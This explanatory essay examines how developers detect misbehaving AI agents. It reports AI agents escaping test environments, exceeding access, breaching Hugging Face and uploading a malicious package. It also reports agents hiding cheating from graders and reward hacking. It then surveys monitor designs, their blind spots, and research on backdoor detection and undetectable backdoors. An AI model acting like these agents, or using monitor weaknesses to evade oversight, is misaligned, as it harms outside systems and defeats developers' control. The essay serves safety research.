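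The search found all four known incidents again, but it may still miss many others. Four successes out of four are compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. A measured detection rate also doesn't account for events left out of the search. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts found only three of the incidents because it left out some tests that also had internet access. The fourth dated from January but was discovered in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

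An agent's normal behaviour also depends on the model and the task. Denning's profiles described people whose habits changed slowly, but developers replace a model within months, and its successor may do the same task differently. In a test of hacking skills, scanning a network and stealing passwords may be the assigned work. One Claude model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. The same commands might have been proper against the right machine, so a monitor would have needed to know which machines the exercise covered. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified those machines.

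An AI agent may learn from its instructions or training what a monitor records, whereas a thief has to guess. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. OpenAI found that some of its models had tried to erase or alter their records to hide cheating from automatic graders, although none of the attempts it found changed the logs that its monitors use. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. Most of the monitoring failures in these cases had simpler causes.

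The developer also has advantages over a bank that watches for thieves. She can read the agent's complete transcript, often including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. She can restart the agent from any point with one detail changed. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly stating that its environment was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model hardly changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief was therefore a poor explanation of its actions.

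### Google's layered monitor

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, uses a cascade of checks to monitor agents that companies run on Google's platform. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes three layers. A lightweight statistical check examines all traffic and flags unusual sessions. A language model then reads each flagged session and gives a verdict with a plain-language explanation. If a case needs closer study, the third layer examines individual tool calls.

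In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its lookup tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call causes an error or breaks a stated rule. The statistical check flags the number and repetitiveness of the calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic copying. The system reports a critical problem with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting the user's access to the tool.

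The design relies on the common assumption that anomalies are statistical outliers, because only outliers reach the language model. If an agent deletes the wrong database with one ordinary command, that action might never reach the model. The example also doesn't show whether the copying is harmful, since the user could be a competitor or an employee checking stock. Google is working on letting companies write their own definitions of anomalies and test them on past traffic, which would help with such cases.

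A customer would also need error rates from real traffic to know whether to trust the 95%. If only one session in 50,000 involved such copying, the evidence would have to raise the odds of copying about 950,000-fold to justify that figure.

Because the analysis runs separately from the agent, it doesn't delay the agent, but it also can't stop the call being analysed. Companies can set their agents to block later calls once a finding passes a chosen severity and probability. That could interrupt copying that takes hundreds of calls, but it would be too late to prevent damage done by a single command.

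### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and were looking for the test's solutions. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warnings that went back to May.

The warnings concerned Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. In May, agents that couldn't get the files they needed began leaving notes for one another on this server. By 26 May, some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet.

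| Date | What staff or tools detected | What followed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board | To act |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop | To act |
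| 5 July | After the agents' activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July | To act fully |
| 8–18 July | Nothing, by OpenAI's account | Agents reached the internet through another flaw and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July | To detect |
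| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of account permissions | Staff linked the agents to the breach the next day and stopped the tests | None, but the breach was over |

The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach. It was correct, and the responders found its cause but misjudged its importance. A port sweep is unsurprising during a hacking test, so the alarm resembled the benign triggers that caused half the alerts at the US supercomputing centre. However, the test only gave the agents a reason to scan a network, not authorisation to scan that one.

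A rule to stop the run whenever there was activity outside the test's own machines would have left less to judgement. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they receive a severe alarm and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This is practical only if severe alarms are rarely false, because each one that staff can't quickly dismiss interrupts the work.

The incident also suggests which sessions to review. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Reviewers who can read only some sessions could take more of them from tasks that may be impossible, without needing an anomaly score. This pattern comes from one incident, but Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that tasks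 are solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a task can't be solved.

### The safeguards that the tests lacked

OpenAI had run the tests without its production safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. It says several of these safeguards would have detected or prevented the breach. Its production classifiers would have flagged the models' answers on high-risk ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. But the test asks for working exploits, so these classifiers would probably also flag an agent that attacked only its assigned target.

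A safeguard called "auto-review" uses a second model to check tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. OpenAI's production instructions and software can also reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level, but these measures work by preventing attacks rather than detecting them.

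OpenAI adds that the chain-of-thought monitor it has deployed since the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own claims about an attack whose details it already knew, and without false-alarm rates they don't show how well the safeguards would work on the next incident. An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alarm on 27 June.

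Anthropic ran similar checks on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers that guard Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But a new monitor that reads chains of thought after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case. It concluded there was no real harm because the model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated.

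In another Anthropic experiment, researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool's output without the preceding transcript, and the copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Adding a second monitor that sees only actions and their results, without the agent's explanation, might therefore help, because it could make different errors from one that reads everything.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

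Staff at Anthropic also failed to act on correct warnings, but these concerned training tasks, not agents' sessions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes automated monitors that check reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. The monitors look for flaws such as ways to earn a reward by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one the monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The monitors missed other flawed environments.

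These dismissals are more likely due to the workload and unclear criteria, because a low base rate can't explain them. When Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that needed fixing. At a base rate of 10%, even a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct in half of the cases it flagged. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

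Leaving a flawed environment in training can affect how a model later behaves as an agent. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments, so it shows that they can cause such behaviour but not how much the dismissed warnings contributed to the incidents.

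The incidents were mainly failures of detection. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of one transcript in ten would have had only about an even chance of including at least one of the seven runs. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide a behaviour instead of giving it up, so Anthropic tries to keep chains of thought out of its training rewards.

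### Looking for unusual internal processing

An agent that reports that a program passes all its tests may have repaired the program or altered the tests, and the report could be identical in both cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to tell these cases apart by examining activity inside the agent's neural network. The developer models this activity on trusted examples, then flags new outputs for which it is different. Unlike the probes that detect misuse by users, such a detector needs no examples of bad behaviour.

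Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with a planted fault. They trained two language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. Most of the detectors learned only from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test was to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names of both kinds. Each group had 16 names, because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising "Alice".

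One of the detectors used the Mahalanobis distance. If *x* is the network's activations on a new prompt, and µ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations on trusted prompts,

distance² = (*x* − µ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − µ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, adjusted for how much normal activations vary in each direction. The average AUC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over different detectors for four of the tasks.

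| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked for every task and model. Llama had learned the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, so there was faulty behaviour to detect. In the population task, the correct answers were all "true" on easy questions and all "false" on hard ones. This harmless difference may have caused the detectors to make errors, but Mistral's detectors did well despite it.

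Using several detectors together might not help much, because scores based on the Mahalanobis distance and on local density had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and network layers. The best average AUC for detectors that learned only from trusted data was 0.85, which would be far too low for the online service. If the scores followed bell curves, a detector with that AUC would catch about 5% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or one a day among 1,000 false alarms. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

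### Testing whether two answers share a mechanism

An adversary can also evade detectors that examine activations by making harmful processing produce normal-looking activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore measures how a network's answers respond to small changes in its weights.

They create many versions of the network, each with slightly different weights. For each version, they measure the loss, or prediction error, on a set of trusted examples. They also measure the loss on the new input, using the original network's answer as the correct one. If the new answer depends on the same processing as the trusted examples, the losses rise and fall together from version to version. For example, changes that disrupt the recognition of wings affect all photographs that the network identifies as aeroplanes by their wings.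 They have less effect on a picture that it labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden pattern. The basic score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of corr(ℓ_*z*, ℓ_*x*)

where ℓ_*z* and ℓ_*x* are the losses on the trusted example and the new input across all versions. A low score marks an anomaly.

Keenan and colleagues also explain why a hidden mechanism should stand out. Planting one in weights that strongly affect normal answers would damage those answers, and people would notice. A stealthy mechanism therefore has to depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect trusted examples.

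The researchers tested the method on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular trigger in the input activates. The image tests covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The performance measure is 0.5 for a defence that changes nothing and 1 for one that stops every attack without reducing normal accuracy. Among versions of the method that judge images one at a time, the best scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score.

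On language models, the method's AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. The best of four activation-based detectors scored only 0.76 on a backdoor that was active when a user's biography implied that he was a software engineer. The researchers also trained a model to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. The new method detected that backdoor perfectly, while the best of the others scored 0.91. But the new method doesn't use activations, so this did not test it against a disguise designed to evade it.

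The method also requires much more computation than a single pass through the network. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second stage, after an activation-based detector that needs less computation and has a low threshold.

### What planted behaviours can show about natural ones

Researchers plant misbehaviour because they have no reliable supply of natural cases, and because they then know exactly which outputs a detector should flag. If a detector misses a simple planted fault, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success is weaker evidence, because a detector that finds one planted fault may still miss another. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe modelled on one that had detected "sleeper agents", which are models with planted harmful behaviour. It scored only 0.64 on Mistral's faulty answers.

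Natural misbehaviour may also depend less on a separate mechanism. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent because persistence is useful in long tasks, and it partly attributes the Hugging Face breach to this trait. If the agents broke in using the same processing they use to solve ordinary problems, a mechanistic detector might find nothing unusual. Keenan and colleagues' theoretical argument wouldn't apply either, because weight changes that reduced persistence would also affect normal work.

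The trusted examples may themselves contain cheating. OpenAI found that cheating had earned rewards during training and had become more common as training went on. If a developer unknowingly included such runs among the trusted examples, the detector would treat cheating as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same trigger as the attack, but nobody knows what share of a trusted set would contain natural cheating.

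### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There are also mathematical limits on what inspecting a model can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can guarantee approval of any application by making tiny changes to it, for example in the last digits of the amount.

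One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company alters the classifier so that it changes its answer when an application contains a valid signature. The bank could submit as many applications as it liked, but without the key it couldn't feasibly find even one on which the original and altered classifiers differ. The method works for any model, provided the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers.

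Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of neural network, a company training a network for a bank can hide a backdoor in it even if the bank has all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training method but tampers with its random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the network from one trained honestly. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out an efficient general test that certifies any network as free of backdoors.

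An attacker who can only poison training labels has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that installing a trigger rule through labelled examples requires the training process to learn that rule. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can repeat the process and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. But the defender needs examples that activate the trigger, and a developer looking for unknown misbehaviour has few or none.

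A monitor has an easier task than an inspector because it only has to judge the input it is given. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a yes-or-no function *f* and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker then replaces *f* with a function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from *f* on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which.

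The trigger must be chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the original and altered functions look alike, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension *d* of the permitted functions. This measures how flexible the functions are, and is the largest number of inputs for which they can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defence works reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The defender takes samples of inputs and the function's answers to them, keeping each sample small enough that most samples contain no altered answer. She learns a new function from each sample and applies it to the suspect input. If most of the new functions give a different answer from the function she received, she flags the input.

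If the altered function differs on one input in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs. The proof guarantees that the defender is right about 98% of the time when the VC dimension *d* is 1,000, but guarantees nothing better than guessing when *d* is 100,000. Large neural networks are flexible enough to have very high VC dimensions. The procedure can also take exponentially long.

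If computing time is limited, defence is still possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all circuits of manageable size. The attacker scrambles the altered function so that the defender can't tell which part of it handles the trigger.

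For some functions, such as decision trees, examining how an answer arises is much faster than learning the function. A decision tree puts an input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a "leaf" with the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a million reaches any particular leaf that is 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve a leaf this deep, in either the original tree or the altered one. An original tree with 100 leaves sends fewer than one random input in 10,000 that deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, which is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection.

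Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training but badly in situations that training rarely included. They acknowledge that the random trigger doesn't fit this case, because natural misbehaviour comes from the model's design and training data. New functions learned from similar data might share the fault, so a vote among them could give the wrong answer. However, the developer of a real model has the full record of its training, whereas the defender in the game doesn't know how the attacker built the altered function. Christiano and colleagues think this record may contain enough information to detect the misbehaviour, but they leave open whether a defender could use it in reasonable computing time.
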